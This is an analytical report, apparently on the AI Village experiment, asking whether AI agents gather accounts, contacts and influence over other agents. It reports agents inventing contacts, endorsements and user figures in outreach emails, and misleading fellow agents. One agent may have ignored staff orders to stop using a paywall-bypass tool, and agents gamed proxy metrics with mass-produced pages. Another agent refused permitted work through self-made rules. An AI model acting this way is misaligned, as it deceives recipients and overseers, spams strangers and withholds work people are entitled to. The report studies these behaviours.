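| January 2026 | The group | Twitter and LinkedIn | Nobody had a working login |

Gemini had lost access to its Google account and asked Google for help on Twitter, including the password in its request. It later explained that it had done so to prove that the account was its own.

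Human-verification tests were another obstacle. Most of the agents failed the picture tests that involve selecting every square with a bus or a traffic light. The Claude models were also reluctant to tick "I am not a robot" boxes, and missed out on useful accounts as a result. An agent with a strong drive for access would presumably have ticked them.

A group can also have an account but be unable to use it. On 31 October 2025, the agents needed to add two spaces to a file in one of their own GitHub projects. According to AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025), they couldn't sign in from the command line. The agent o3 generated six access tokens, none of which worked, and the file was still unchanged at the end of the day.

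Three months later, the agents built a personality quiz and looked for somewhere to promote it. AI Digest's *Create and promote a “Which AI Village Agent Are You?” personality quiz!* reports that they had no social media logins, so they couldn't use Claude 3.7 Sonnet's Twitter account, if it still existed. The agents emailed their 37 Substack subscribers, but none of them completed the quiz. They had more success on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed a staff member for the last step of registration. Gemini later got its own Moltbook account verified through a tweet by a human supporter, according to AI Digest.

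Agents' notes can leave out real accounts, and they sometimes list accounts that never existed. In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Tekofsky describes giving o3 a fresh memory and asking it to open a Twitter account. It got stuck and made up a username and password as placeholders. Once o3 compresses its notes, it can forget that such details are fake, and Tekofsky found that this happened often with o3 and not with the other agents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported that its merchandise store had Instagram and Google landing pages, until a fan wrote to say that they didn't exist.

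Many of these failures show only that the agents were bad at using websites. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), which compares the Village with other long tests of agents, lists trouble with graphical interfaces among its main limitations. The agents did best on networks built for agents and on sites that had few requirements for new users, such as Telegraph, where Claude Opus 4 published its shop articles. During the 2026 charity drive, Claude Opus joined ClawPrint, a small blogging site for AI agents with 37 writers. Tekofsky counted 187,460 comments there, of which Opus had written 187,270 (99.9%). These comments were excessive in the everyday sense, but they had no obvious benefit for the charity and gave Opus no new power to act.

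### Build time and paywalled pages

Agents can also use up a shared resource. By the summer of 2026, the Village's agents were publishing many of their websites through GitLab, which limits how many minutes of server time a group can use to build its projects. The whole Village ran out of minutes at the end of August and again by early October, according to a model-written summary by AI Digest. One fiction project had published 60 chapters in a day, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's animal welfare site passed 66,600 pages in mid-September. AI Digest does not say which agent used the most minutes.

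"Hoarding" poorly describes how the agents used the quota, because none of them saved minutes for later. Each agent had its own goal, and many measured their progress in pages or chapters, so they used build time to raise those numbers. Everyone bore the consequences, much as in the shared fishery of the GovSim simulations. An earlier website, for a puzzle game, had gone down at its launch in November 2025 because it exceeded the free limit of the hosting company Netlify, and the agents moved it to GitHub.

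A more serious case involves Kimi K3, whose main project was a scenario of the next 20 years of AI progress. On 3 November 2026, a staff member asked it to delete a tool it had built for reading paywalled websites, then asked again. Three days later, the same person asked it to stop accessing those sites, then followed up. AI Digest found no reply to any of the four messages.

The access probably served Kimi K3's goal, since reading news and research would help with a long forecast. Kimi K3 also sought the access, since it had to build the tool. If it kept going after staff told it to stop, it was putting access ahead of a direct instruction. The third request suggests that it did, or at least that staff thought so. But Kimi K3 didn't answer, and it may have missed the message, as other agents have while consolidating, or complied without saying so. The only account is a model's summary of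 four busy months, so someone would need to check Kimi K3's screen recordings before treating this as defiance.

### Followers and an invented mailing list

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had more than 400 Twitter followers by June 2025, after more than 100 posts. GPT-5.4 gained barely ten during the 2026 charity drive. These counts are a poor basis for comparing the models, because Sonnet had posted through two long goals, with viewers in the group chat every day, while GPT-5.4 had a few weeks and no such audience.

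Sonnet's account is the clearest example of an agent putting its access to use. Sonnet kept the account when the charity drive ended and used it to publicise the story event. The new goal also called for publicity, so keeping the account isn't necessarily a sign of attachment to an audience. Through one of its tweets, Sonnet found Larissa Schiavo, who volunteered to run the event on the day.

The agents' mailing list was less useful. While they were promoting the event, o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and told Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with "Mailing-List-Export-93" in its name, and all four agents then searched for the nonexistent contacts for four days. The list is probably the imaginary document that Kozobarich describes. o3 also reported digital fingerprints for files that didn't exist. When Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox, it found the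 addresses of the other agents and the staff help desk. Sonnet found much the same addresses, plus three venues.

Two days before the event, Opus checked the actual form and found that eight real people had signed up without anyone noticing. By Tekofsky's estimate, the agents had each spent more than eight hours on contacts that didn't exist. The search itself wasn't excessive, because the goal called for guests. But a researcher who measured accumulation from the agents' notes would have recorded 93 contacts and missed the eight people who had signed up.

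The event took place in Dolores Park, San Francisco, on 18 June 2025. AI Digest's recap reports 23 attendees and the model-written summary reports about 25, which is about a quarter of the target. o3, whose job was to find a venue, had emailed only one in 26 days. Staff helped by ending the venue search and providing someone to film.

Staff did much more for a second event in June 2026. Schiavo, now officially assisting the agents, offered them two venues and signed the rental agreement. More than 70 people signed up and 15 came, according to AI Digest (2026). The agents still had this useful contact from the year before largely because staff had brought her back.

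### Emails to charities, hospitals and journalists

In October 2025, the agents built a website that checks which welfare benefits a person might qualify for. Reddit blocked their attempts to publicise it, so they emailed more than 50 charities in a day. They sent at least 60 emails in all, and possibly more than 70, including follow-ups with a "TODAY ONLY" deadline. Apart from automatic replies, they heard only from Heifer International, which declined.

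The next goal was to create a popular daily puzzle game. The agents sent another 120 to 150 emails to games journalists, schools and the wellness programmes of healthcare organisations, according to AI Digest's *Create a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle*. None of Claude Haiku 4.5's 60 emails to healthcare addresses bounced, while six of the 29 that Claude Opus 4.1 sent to technology and gaming addresses did. The agents treated this as a discovery about which addresses work, but an email that doesn't bounce may still go unread. The game had 25 visitors by the end of the period. The agents estimated that 45% to 57% of traffic came from email, which would be 11 to 14 visitors.

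Both goals required users, so the agents had to find some. They put notable effort into counting messages, which became a proxy for interest. AI Digest describes an "Email Reliability Matrix" and reports that the agents fixed the game's share button only on the last day, when they noticed that it didn't copy a link.

### What the emails claimed

Tekofsky examined the outreach of four Claude agents, Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4.1 and Haiku 4.5, which tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks. Most of the emails contained false statements, despite the Claude models' scruples about the robot box. Most also went to addresses the agents had invented, so only a few dozen reached a person. The model-written summaries of the two goals imply a lower total of roughly 180 to 220 emails, and nobody has published a full list.

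The falsehoods about the benefits website grew out of Heifer's refusals. Two Heifer representatives had written separately to Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 to say no. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a polite refusal showed that Heifer had reviewed the tool, and told the other agents that this was "social proof". In later emails, it wrote that Heifer found the tool valuable and had tested how fast it loaded, though it was o3 that had run that test. Haiku claimed that Heifer had adopted the tool, and Opus eventually claimed that Heifer was deploying it around the world.

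Opus's notes contained both the refusal it had received from Heifer and Sonnet's claim of support, and Tekofsky suggests that it held the two beliefs without noticing the conflict. That explanation can't cover the puzzle game, where the agents made false claims without having misread a refusal. Sonnet 4.5 told a video-maker that it had followed his channel "for years", Haiku reported that healthcare organisations across the country were using the game, and Sonnet 3.7 made up testimonials from teachers. Sonnet 3.7 also invented user numbers, and its recorded reasoning for some of them was that they would demonstrate relevance.

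The other agents sent too few emails for a fair comparison. GPT-5 sent seven, with the same kind of false claims, and Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven accurate ones. In the puzzle campaign, most of the Claude agents stayed truthful for the first five to ten emails, so Gemini might also have become less truthful if it had sent more.

It is harder to establish whether the Claude agents meant to deceive. Tekofsky had seen no case in which an agent wrote down an intention to lie and then lied. Tekofsky reports that a later review of 109,000 summaries of agents' reasoning, covering all kinds of work, found 64 cases (about 0.06%) in which an agent said it would fabricate something and then did. The true figure could be higher, because agents don't write down everything that influences them.

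Reputation is also a resource, and here the agents claimed one they hadn't earned. They used it as a means of winning users for an assigned project, but the claim shows that they would sacrifice accuracy to gain support. Staff had already had to step in that September, when the agents were recruiting people for an experiment and risked misleading them about payment and ethical approval. The agents recruited 39 of the 126 participants they wanted.

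### Messages left unanswered

The agents wrote to strangers while people who wanted to talk to them waited for replies. According to AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025), staff let each agent choose its own goal on 8 December 2025 and suggested emptying its inbox as a side task, because some agents had messages from interested people. Gemini 3 Pro completed the task by archiving every email at once. In 2026, Binksmith reported that agents still often left incoming mail unread.

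An agent that wanted contacts for their own sake would have started with these people, who had already shown interest and were easy to find. The agents ignored them, which is fairly good evidence against such a desire. But the agents may simply have seldom checked their inboxes, because their instructions and metrics were about other tasks.

Some agents have since made use of a human contact. In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 and a collaborator called Nervli published a paper. In October, the pair coached Claude 3 Opus after login failures locked it out, and it wrote its first poem.

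### The email to Rob Pike

On 22 December 2025, staff told the ten agents to do as many acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week. An act counted only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. The agents sent thank-you emails to programmers, teachers and craft bloggers, and checked each email by looking for it in the Sent folder. According to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the tally by Christmas Day was 157 acts, with one confirmed warm reply, from a chair-caning business.

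That morning, Claude Opus 4.5 emailed Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go and the text encoding UTF-8, to thank him for showing that good solutions often come from removing complexity. Pike posted the email on the social network Bluesky with a reply saying he couldn't remember the last time he was so angry. He objected to the money and equipment that companies were putting into AI, and to being thanked by a machine for striving for simpler software.

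The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reconstructed the episode from the Village's public records in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*. The email to Pike was Opus's third that day, after emails to the programming-language designers Anders Hejlsberg and Guido van Rossum. Opus announced each step in the chat, confirmed that its Sent folder had gone from 58 messages to 59, and began looking for a fourth recipient.

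Willison criticized Sage more than the model. He argued that the problem was letting the agents write to strangers without human review, whereas AI Digest's article on false claims had described the agents' mistakes as the problem. He thought only a person should decide to take up a stranger's time. He also thought signing the emails "Claude Opus 4.5" was a mistake, because some readers blamed Anthropic, which had no part in running the experiment.

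Binksmith replied that the agents had not emailed many people until recently, and that staff had now told them not to send unsolicited email. He accepted that Sage should probably have told them this during the poverty goal, but thought the emails had wasted very little of anyone's time. He defended giving agents email accounts because Sage wanted to see how they handled real tasks. Gizmodo called the response breezy. The defence is partly convincing for shops and events, where people choose to take part, but it does little to justify the thank-you notes, whose recipients had not agreed to take part.

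Opus sought out Pike because its goal rewarded the number of people it reached, and after emailing him it moved on to the next name. It was not using the emails to collect contacts, and Willison's reconstruction contains no evidence that it planned to keep in touch or ask for anything.

By Binksmith's account, the agents accepted the ban and changed their approach completely. Van Rossum had told them to stop, and another programmer, Dan Abramov, had asked them to tell the whole Village that spam is not kindness. When staff also ruled out comments and code contributions on GitHub, the agents dropped those too. They built a form through which people could ask for help, and spent the afternoon waiting for an approval that didn't come. Willison first thought that a prompt was a weak remedy and that Sage should disable the email accounts, then realised that an agent with a browser could register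 for free webmail elsewhere. The agents had a drive to reach people, but there is no sign that any of them used this easy way around the ban. Staff later replaced the ban with a process for approving outreach.

### Agents that limit their own contact

By the summer of 2026, some agents were avoiding contact that staff allowed. The clearest case is GPT-5.6 Luna. Its assigned goal was to reach out to other AI agents, and it needed no approval to do so, but it filled its memory with rules against bothering anyone. When automated prompts flagged it as idle, it replied that it was applying "an intentional consent-and-scope gate". AI Digest reports that it received more of these prompts than any other agent.

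The rules remained in place after the goal ended. AI Digest's *GPT-5.6 Luna* (2026) reproduces Luna's notes from 4 December, when the Village's goal was to maximise its own joy. Luna wrote that it intended to "remain silent unless a fresh, bounded request explicitly names GPT-5.6 Luna". It had also noted that the goal did not in itself authorise any work.

GPT-5.6 Terra is similar but less extreme. It does precise work on well-defined tasks and tends to wait for permission when the goal is open-ended, according to the model-written profile in AI Digest's *GPT-5.6 Terra* (2026). Its December notes include a reminder to preserve its "boundaries" while browsing for pleasure. They also list a creative pseudonym with its own online handle. If Terra no longer posts under that name, the handle is leftover access.

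Luna avoided contacts even though this meant giving up progress on its goal, whereas an agent with a drive to accumulate would have sought them. It isn't clear where the rules came from. OpenAI's training may have made these models cautious, or Luna may have read too much into the Village's limits on writing to humans. Persistent memory could then have made a passing caution permanent, since Luna could restate the rule and make it stricter each time it rewrote its notes.

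In October 2026, Claude Haiku 5.5 repeatedly declined a staff member's instruction to post on a website called delve.town. Fable 5 and Nervli traced the refusals to a passage in the system prompt for Claude models, so Haiku was probably obeying the prompt rather than a rule of its own.

Other agents were still trying to reach people. Gemini 3.1 Pro sent nearly identical messages to a dozen developers of retro games, and staff approved each one. In November, a staff member told it that its Twitter posts had become repetitive and offered it a week off from posting and outreach, and it accepted.

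DeepSeek-V3.2 went further beyond its goal, which was to build relationships with other agents. In late August, a staff member halted one of its outreach plans to remind it of that goal. In October, it asked twice for permission to contact people who hadn't written to it, and staff refused both requests as unwelcome. The goal did not call for these contacts, and DeepSeek sought them after being corrected, so its requests come closer to excess than most of the email campaigns do. But it asked first, and it kept poor track of its own contacts. In September, another agent found that seven comments DeepSeek had counted in a GitHub campaign had never appeared on the site.

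## Leadership and influence among agents

DeepSeek-V3.2 needed permission to write to strangers, but it could write to other Village agents without limit. An agent that can get others to work for it can get more done than it could alone in the same time. Such influence is hard to measure because agents that frequently ask each other for things may only be dividing up a job.

### How one agent moves another

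The simplest way to influence another agent is to ask it for something in the group chat. A less visible way is to write code that others use. The agents can't open files on each other's computers, so Gemini 3 Pro wrote a short program that splits a file into pieces small enough to post in the chat. The rest of the Village adopted the program within hours, according to AI Digest's *Gemini 3 Pro*, a model-written profile.

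Controlling a shared project gives an agent more lasting influence. In the census of AI agents that began in November 2026, only five named agents could add work to the project's main version, according to Claude Opus 5's notes, published by AI Digest. The others depended on those five to get anything onto the published map.

An agent can also try to influence agents that join later. According to AI Digest, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 46-section Village Operations Handbook, which includes onboarding advice, and an archive of the Village with 44,363 "chambers". Staff say that many of the memories in the archive are distorted or missing. Few newcomers seem to read such documents, because the agents don't point them out. Kozobarich compares this with TerraLingua, a simulated world whose agents could leave written artifacts behind. Information there became more stable when later agents read and reworked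 the artifacts, but unused artifacts had little effect.

Claims that agents copy into their memories can have a stronger effect. In March 2026 the agents built a video game together while secret saboteurs tried to slip references to eggs into the code, and the group could vote out anyone it suspected. It voted out the Claude Code version of Opus 4.5 after a technical failure. According to Kozobarich, a staff member explained the next day that the failure was real, but the agents let the vote stand, and one recorded in its memory that the expelled agent had been "falsely claiming platform issues".

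A confident denial can also persuade other agents. During the same game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned in the chat that it was a saboteur, then denied saying so. Another agent produced the timestamped messages, but Sonnet insisted that its colleagues were confusing its private memory with the chat. By the end of the day, several of them doubted the record, and the agent that had first noticed the confession had apologised. Outside the game, *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions* (floomf2653) describes agents reinforcing one another's mistakes in a period when one of them refused to repay a loan.

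### Who directs whom

AI Digest's profiles count how often each agent directs others and how often others direct it. The published rates fit a simple formula:

net rate = (requests made − requests received) / hours in the Village

An agent has a positive rate if it makes more requests than it receives. Fine-Tuned Leader, for example, made 111 requests and received 12 in 27 hours, so its rate is (111 − 12) / 27, or 3.7 an hour. AI Digest doesn't explain in the profiles how it decides that a message is a request or that an agent has carried it out.

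The table below combines counts from AI Digest's *Fine-Tuned Leader*, *Claude Opus 4.8* and *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, and from the profiles of four other agents. Each row gives the percentage of requests that recipients agreed to, then the percentage they carried out.

| Agent | Requests made | Others agreed / carried out | Requests received | Agent agreed / carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 422 | 98% / 96% | 242 | 94% / 90% |
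| Claude Opus 5 | 214 | 95% / 92% | 36 | 64% / 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 155 | 97% / 86% | 450 | 96% / 88% |
| Fine-Tuned Leader | 111 | 100% / 99% | 12 | 80% / 33% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28 | 100% / 93% | 5 | 100% / 100% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 4 | 100% / 100% | 40 | 97% / 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | – | 11 | 27% / 27% |

Agents agree to most requests, whoever makes them. Gemini 2.5 Pro received nearly three times as many requests as it made, yet other agents agreed to 97% of its requests, about the same rate as for anyone else's. A high agreement rate is therefore better evidence of the recipients' willingness to help than of the requester's authority.

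The agents that direct the most have changed over time and from room to room:

| Period | Highest net rate per hour | Lowest net rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Spring and summer 2025 | o3 and o4-mini, +0.4 | Claude Opus 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, −0.2 |
| Winter 2025–26 | Gemini 3.1 Pro and o3, +0.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 and two others, −0.1 |
| Second chat room, 2026 | DeepSeek-V3.2, +1.0 | Claude Haiku 4.5, −0.7 |
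| First chat room, June 2026 | Fine-Tuned Leader, +3.7 | Kimi K2.6, −1.1 |
| General room, from July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, +0.3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, −0.5 |

Some of these rates are based on very little data. AI Digest's timeline shows that o4-mini joined one day and left the next, so its +0.4 may come from a single request. In the general room, even the most active directors made only about one more request than they received every three hours. That table also omits the agent with the most formal authority, Claude Fable 5.2, which Opus 5's notes list as the sole leader of the census.

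An agent may direct others a great deal because its job requires it. From July 2026, Opus 4.8's assigned goal was to help every other agent reach its goal, and it spent much of that time publishing Gemini 2.5 Pro's web serial. This meant it had to ask Gemini for chapters, corrections and new titles. But it also began writing chapters itself, which gave it more control over the story than a publisher needs. According to AI Digest's summary, it admitted this on 10 September and gave Gemini a series of its own.

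An agent may also direct others because it can't do the work itself. DeepSeek-V3.2 already relied on other agents for tasks that need a mouse, and for two days in May 2026 its command line also failed. According to AI Digest's summary of that week, it kept a project going by having other agents carry out the steps. Its requests during those days may reflect its broken tools more than any tendency to lead.

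An agent can also have less control over other agents than their agreement suggests. During the census, GPT-6 Astra told Gemini 2.5 Pro several times to stop taking on work that nobody had assigned to it. Gemini promised "disciplined, silent inaction" each time. It then announced that it had received the go-ahead to publish, but the message was meant for another agent.

### The election of January 2026

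During a holiday in June 2025, the agents set up a rotating leadership, according to AI Digest's timeline. On 5 January 2026, staff told them to elect a leader who would choose the goal for the week.

The GPT agents all went off to run the election infrastructure, according to staff, but they did it poorly. AI Digest's *Elect a village leader. They choose this week's goal!*, a model-written summary, describes how GPT-5 drew up a timetable and a ballot form but never published the form. The agents voted in the chat instead, fifty minutes after the deadline, and each could approve several candidates. DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro got nine approvals each. The Village had about 11 agents at the time, so most voters must have approved at least two of the three. DeepSeek won the runoff 7–1–0.

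Agents can also gain power by running an election. The next day, the agents' prompt still included an instruction to elect a leader, but GPT-5.1 ruled that DeepSeek's term lasted a week, not a day, which kept DeepSeek in office without another vote. However, the GPT agents had nothing obvious to gain from the ruling, and a group that wanted control would more likely have nominated a candidate.

DeepSeek chose an interactive fiction game as the week's project, and the agents spent three days fixing it. On Friday they voted again, and DeepSeek won 9–0, including the vote of its opponent, Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepSeek then chose to build a knowledge base about the Village. The agents collected 40 entries, but the finished archive remained on DeepSeek's computer because it was too long to post in the chat.

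Neither project gave DeepSeek any power beyond its term. Its candidacy also shows little about its motives, since staff had asked for a leader and someone had to run. DeepSeek's net directing rate that winter was +0.0, but the figure covers about 16 weeks, so one busy week in charge could easily fail to show up in it.

### A leader the agents built themselves

In May 2026, staff asked the agents in the first chat room to fine-tune their own leader, which meant training an existing model further on examples of the behaviour they wanted. The task let the agents decide what kind of leader they would have, and an agent that wanted lasting influence could have tried to train its own priorities into the new leader.

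Tekofsky's *AIs finetune their own leader* (2026) reports that the agents aimed much lower. GPT-5.5 specified a manager that would do little more than hand out tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 proposed training a very small model and drafted ten example situations while the others were still getting started. One showed how to respond kindly to an agent that had been silent for four hours, and another how to avoid forcing a consensus. Gemini 3.5 Flash suggested a larger model. Opus ignored the suggestion and assumed that GPT-5.5 agreed with Opus's plan. It then told Kimi K2.6 that the group had nearly reached a consensus, and Kimi accepted.

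Opus had the most influence on the early design because it worked fastest and reported more agreement than there was. It may have overstated the agreement to get its own way, but it may also have been rushing to start training. It had nothing ambitious to impose, and its plan made the leader weaker.

The agents added 25 examples from the Village's history to the first ten. They never used more than 89 examples in a training run, whereas Tekofsky says even simple behaviours usually take hundreds or thousands. On the tenth attempt, they got a leader based on the small model Qwen3-8B running in the Village. It sent a chat message but could not use any other tool. On the third day, staff told the agents to use the most capable model they could train, which was another Kimi K2.6.

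The agents prompted the existing Kimi to act like the leader they wanted, then trained the new version on 22 of its answers. They asked for a leader that was concise, calm and evidence-seeking, and that built consensus but was willing to make reversible decisions. Claude Opus 4.8, which had just joined, found that earlier versions kept writing placeholders partly because the test left out the current goal. Adding one line to the prompt raised one version's score from 0.793 to 0.927, according to AI Digest's summary. The group voted unanimously to keep the final Kimi version.

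On 1 June staff installed a permanent leader with the goal "Follow your leader!" Within minutes it had read the memory left by its temporary predecessor. It put its four colleagues to work on Village Pulse, a dashboard of statistics about the Village. They worked on it for 20 hours over five days, under orders that often included "NO pausing. NO searching. NO standing by."

The followers could vote the leader out at any time, but nobody called a vote. Tekofsky suggests that its orders kept them too busy to judge its leadership, and that their habit of seeking consensus also protected it. They praised it until the end. But according to AI Digest, Opus 4.8 kept pausing despite the ban, and the leader's 99% success rate doesn't seem to reflect this. The leader also mattered less than its rate of orders suggests. When it ran out of credits for an hour on 5 June, its colleagues merged eight more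 sets of changes without it.

Fine-Tuned Leader has the highest directing rate in the profiles, but this is very weak evidence of a wish to rule, because its makers trained it to give orders and staff told the other agents to follow them. The makers' choices are more informative. They had a rare chance to shape an authority over themselves, and they mostly tried to save time and training costs, though staff had not asked them to.

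Tekofsky suggests the agents may have been doing the smallest version of the task that a person could have meant. Their long history in the Village may also have changed the kind of leadership they favored. When Tekofsky asked separate instances of Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 about good leadership, both argued against micromanagement, yet the group had built something close to it. One run cannot show whether this contrast came from the agents' experience in the Village or from the difference between answering a question and doing the work.

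### DeepSeek-V3.2 and the agents it misled

Some agents take charge without being elected. Staff say that particular models tend to appoint themselves leader, with DeepSeek-V3.2 the bossiest and GPT-5.6 Sol the least bossy. They have also detected a higher rate of duping other agents in DeepSeek than in any other model. They conclude that neither seeking authority nor getting it tracks how capable or well aligned a model is in other ways.

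The delegation figures are broadly consistent with this. In the general room, DeepSeek's rate is +0.2, while much newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are at about zero. In 2025, o3, the agent that invented the mailing list, was one of the top directors. But Opus 5, also a strong recent model, is at the top of the table, so capability doesn't seem to prevent an agent from directing others either.

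Talking more has not given DeepSeek much more control. It posts 20.8 messages an hour in the general room, about twice as many as any other agent, but makes only roughly one net request per 100 messages. Opus 5 posts 2.9 messages an hour but makes about one net request per ten, so its hourly directing rate is slightly higher than DeepSeek's.

DeepSeek sometimes changed what the group did. During the egg game, it decided that the uneven spacing in GPT-5's code was a hidden message. It assigned the letters E and G to the spaces and produced the string EGGEEEGEEGGEEG. Kozobarich reports that the code contained no egg and the spacing had no pattern, but the Village voted GPT-5 out.

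DeepSeek also tried to persuade Gemini 2.5 Pro to adopt a performance measure that DeepSeek had made up. Gemini was easy to influence because it agrees to almost everything and was recovering from a period in which it believed its environment was hostile. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to go along with the measure. This is among the more worrying cases because DeepSeek was pressing a false standard on an agent already struggling to tell which of its beliefs were true.

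DeepSeek may not have meant to deceive anyone, since many of its false reports look like honest mistakes. According to AI Digest, it told others that changing timestamps on Moltbook proved that the site's administrators were reviewing it, then admitted that the updates were automatic. Its claim to have run experiments for Kimi K2.6 is harder to excuse. It later admitted that some of these were simulations because it lacked the access to run them.

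It was not an especially good liar when lying was part of the task. *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* (Tekofsky, 2026) reports that only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 deceived the rest of the Village during the egg game, both on their second try, while DeepSeek became paranoid. Its high rate of misleading others may come from careless reporting and from posting twice as often as any other agent, which gives it more chances to say something false.

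DeepSeek comes closer than the other agents to seeking influence that its goals didn't require. In late May 2026, when the agents in its room could choose their own projects, it spent a day analysing the others' projects and organising the rollout of its own method across the Village. Its goal from July to November concerned relationships with outside agents and gave it no authority over its colleagues. During the census, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 asked it to stop posting status updates, and it posted eight more after the second request. The updates were a nuisance, but they contained no orders and brought it no new powers, so they are better evidence of a habit than of a drive for control.

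### Agents that refuse

Refusals limit how much any agent can gain by asking. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed to three of the 11 requests it received. According to AI Digest, Sol turned down offers to relay messages through Substack and invitations to take part in wellbeing studies. Most of these requests had little to do with its own assigned goal. Sol also checked other agents' figures, which made it harder for them to gain a reputation they hadn't earned.

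Staff say that agents used to work together by default and now respond to each other in more varied ways. The early figures fit this, since Claude Opus 4 agreed to 97% of requests in 2025. Opus 4.8 agreed to 94% overall but often declined promotional campaigns, and Opus 5 agreed to 64%. However, Sol's 11 requests are too few to establish a trend.

GPT-5.1, GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Luna also repeatedly warned DeepSeek about awarding itself points for relationships. DeepSeek apologised but kept counting them. It corrected itself more reliably when another agent checked a specific claim, as Opus 4.8 did with the seven GitHub comments that had never appeared.

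Agents can refuse power as well as requests. Sonnet 4.6 drew the role of saboteur in the egg game, refused to plant anything, and told the group it had refused. Staff suggest that it didn't want to risk a vote that would stop it from working on the game. If so, it put its access to the project ahead of its assigned role, a mild form of the self-protection Omohundro predicted. Or it may simply have been reluctant to deceive its colleagues.

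### Moltbook, ClawPrint and the return on volume

Outside the Village, agents can seek influence on websites built for them, such as the Reddit-like Moltbook. Many of its users run on OpenClaw, software that gives an agent access to everything on a person's computer. *Into the mist* (Clark, 2026) describes tens of thousands of agents there by the beginning of February 2026, discussing security flaws, promoting cryptocurrency scams and proposing that agents treat Claude as a god. One popular kind of post analysed what the ten most popular posts had in common, so some agents, or the people behind them, were already studying how to get attention.

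Clark, who works at Anthropic, compares such a site to a giant scratchpad that every agent can read and write on. An agent could use it to influence others that arrive with no history of their own, or to coordinate with many agents at once. This would be a much larger version of the Village's notes for newcomers. But Clark raises this possibility as a question about the future, and the Village's experience suggests that the main difficulty is getting other agents to read a post and act on it.

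ClawPrint, where Claude Opus left its 187,270 comments, is the clearest test of whether commenting more brings more influence. Tekofsky counted 3,366 posts there, so Opus wrote about 56 comments per post. Everyone else together left 190 comments, so Opus got at most one reply for every 986 comments it wrote.

The drive raised little, and Tekofsky doesn't report that any of its donors came through ClawPrint, though some of the site's other writers may have read the comments without answering, and a few may have told their humans about the charity. An agent trying to build a following would have had good reason to try something else long before its hundred-thousandth comment, but Opus seems to have kept going because it could always write another one.

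DeepSeek's experience with outside agents was similar until it offered something they could use. It emailed agents unsolicited offers of mentorship, but most ignored it, and several asked not to hear from it again. In the autumn, with staff approval, it sent a bug report to a site called SwarmMemo and earned 1,500 of the site's credits. A few outside agents also took part in its memory experiments, and one called Settler accepted paid contracts from it in a farming game. These relationships weren't excessive, since DeepSeek's goal called for them, and they brought it more cooperation than its mass emails had.

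## Four months of assigned maximisation and the unpaid loan

On 6 July 2026, staff assigned 22 goals, telling each agent to maximise something different. DeepSeek-V3.2's goal was to build relationships with outside agents. Claude Opus 4.5 had to maximise its Substack subscribers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 the wellbeing of animals and GLM-5.2 the wellbeing of AIs. Agents that joined later usually got a goal of their own, but GPT-6.1 Sol arrived without one and began by reviewing other agents' work. On 5 November a staff member announced that the goals would soon end, and the agents posted their final totals the next day.

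If Village agents tend to accumulate resources, that tendency should be visible in these four months. No total would have completed the assigned goals, and some of them explicitly named a resource, such as subscribers or play money.

### What the agents counted

Most of the results below are the agents' own counts, which AI Digest reports in model-written summaries.

| Agent | Goal | Reported result | What is known about it |
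|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Mathematics | 481 conjectures disproved, 15 retracted | Other agents reran many of the checks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Animal wellbeing | 122,729 web pages | In August, Bing had indexed about 0.14% of the site |
| GLM-5.2 | AI wellbeing | 81,364 "patterns" | GLM-5.2 later valued the first 200 above the rest |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Substack subscribers | 2,089 to 2,148 | The count had stayed near 1,900 for months |
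| Claude Opus 4.7 | Daily players of its game | About 10, after a peak of 32 | Most players came from the Village |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Relationships with outside agents | A self-awarded score of 98.2 | It fell to about 30 after another agent checked |

The counts that an agent could raise by itself grew enormously. Those that depended on other people hardly grew.

The wellbeing of the world's animals is hard to measure, so Sonnet 4.6 counted the pages of its Animal Welfare Hub and announced a milestone every 50 to 100 pages. According to AI Digest's *Claude Sonnet 4.6*, the agent recognised the problem early, writing that it couldn't see its traffic and that page count "alone doesn't translate into improved animal welfare". It still went on to write another 120,000 pages. When Sonnet checked Bing in August, the search engine would have listed fewer than 100 of the site's pages, even if the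 site had already reached its mid-September size of 66,600. Sonnet began notifying search engines of new pages, which helped, but otherwise carried on as before. In November it reviewed the aims it had set for its work sessions and found that within three weeks they had narrowed to raising the page count.

GLM-5.2 started with a survey and a charter. By September it was running a production line that turned each research paper into one numbered "pattern", stored in eight files in English and Chinese. AI Digest's *GLM-5.2* puts the count at 10,000 by 3 October and 40,000 on 15 October. The Village ran for about 72 hours between those dates, so GLM produced more than 400 patterns an hour, though it averaged only about 106 computer actions an hour over its whole stay. A script must have done most of the writing, and GLM can't have thought much about any one paper. GLM spent much of its remaining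 effort repairing the production line, which had left 900 entries displaying as raw code. When DeepSeek suggested testing the site for accessibility, GLM answered that it was "focused on maximizing deployment throughput".

Opus 5's count followed its goal more closely. The model joined on 24 July and was making a word puzzle until a staff member moved it to mathematics. It then looked for counterexamples to conjectures, mostly about graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. Each of these graph conjectures makes a claim about every graph of some type, so a single counterexample disproves it, and anyone can check that counterexample with a short program. The model had seven disproofs by the end of its first day on the task, 197 by the end of August and 481 by 6 November.

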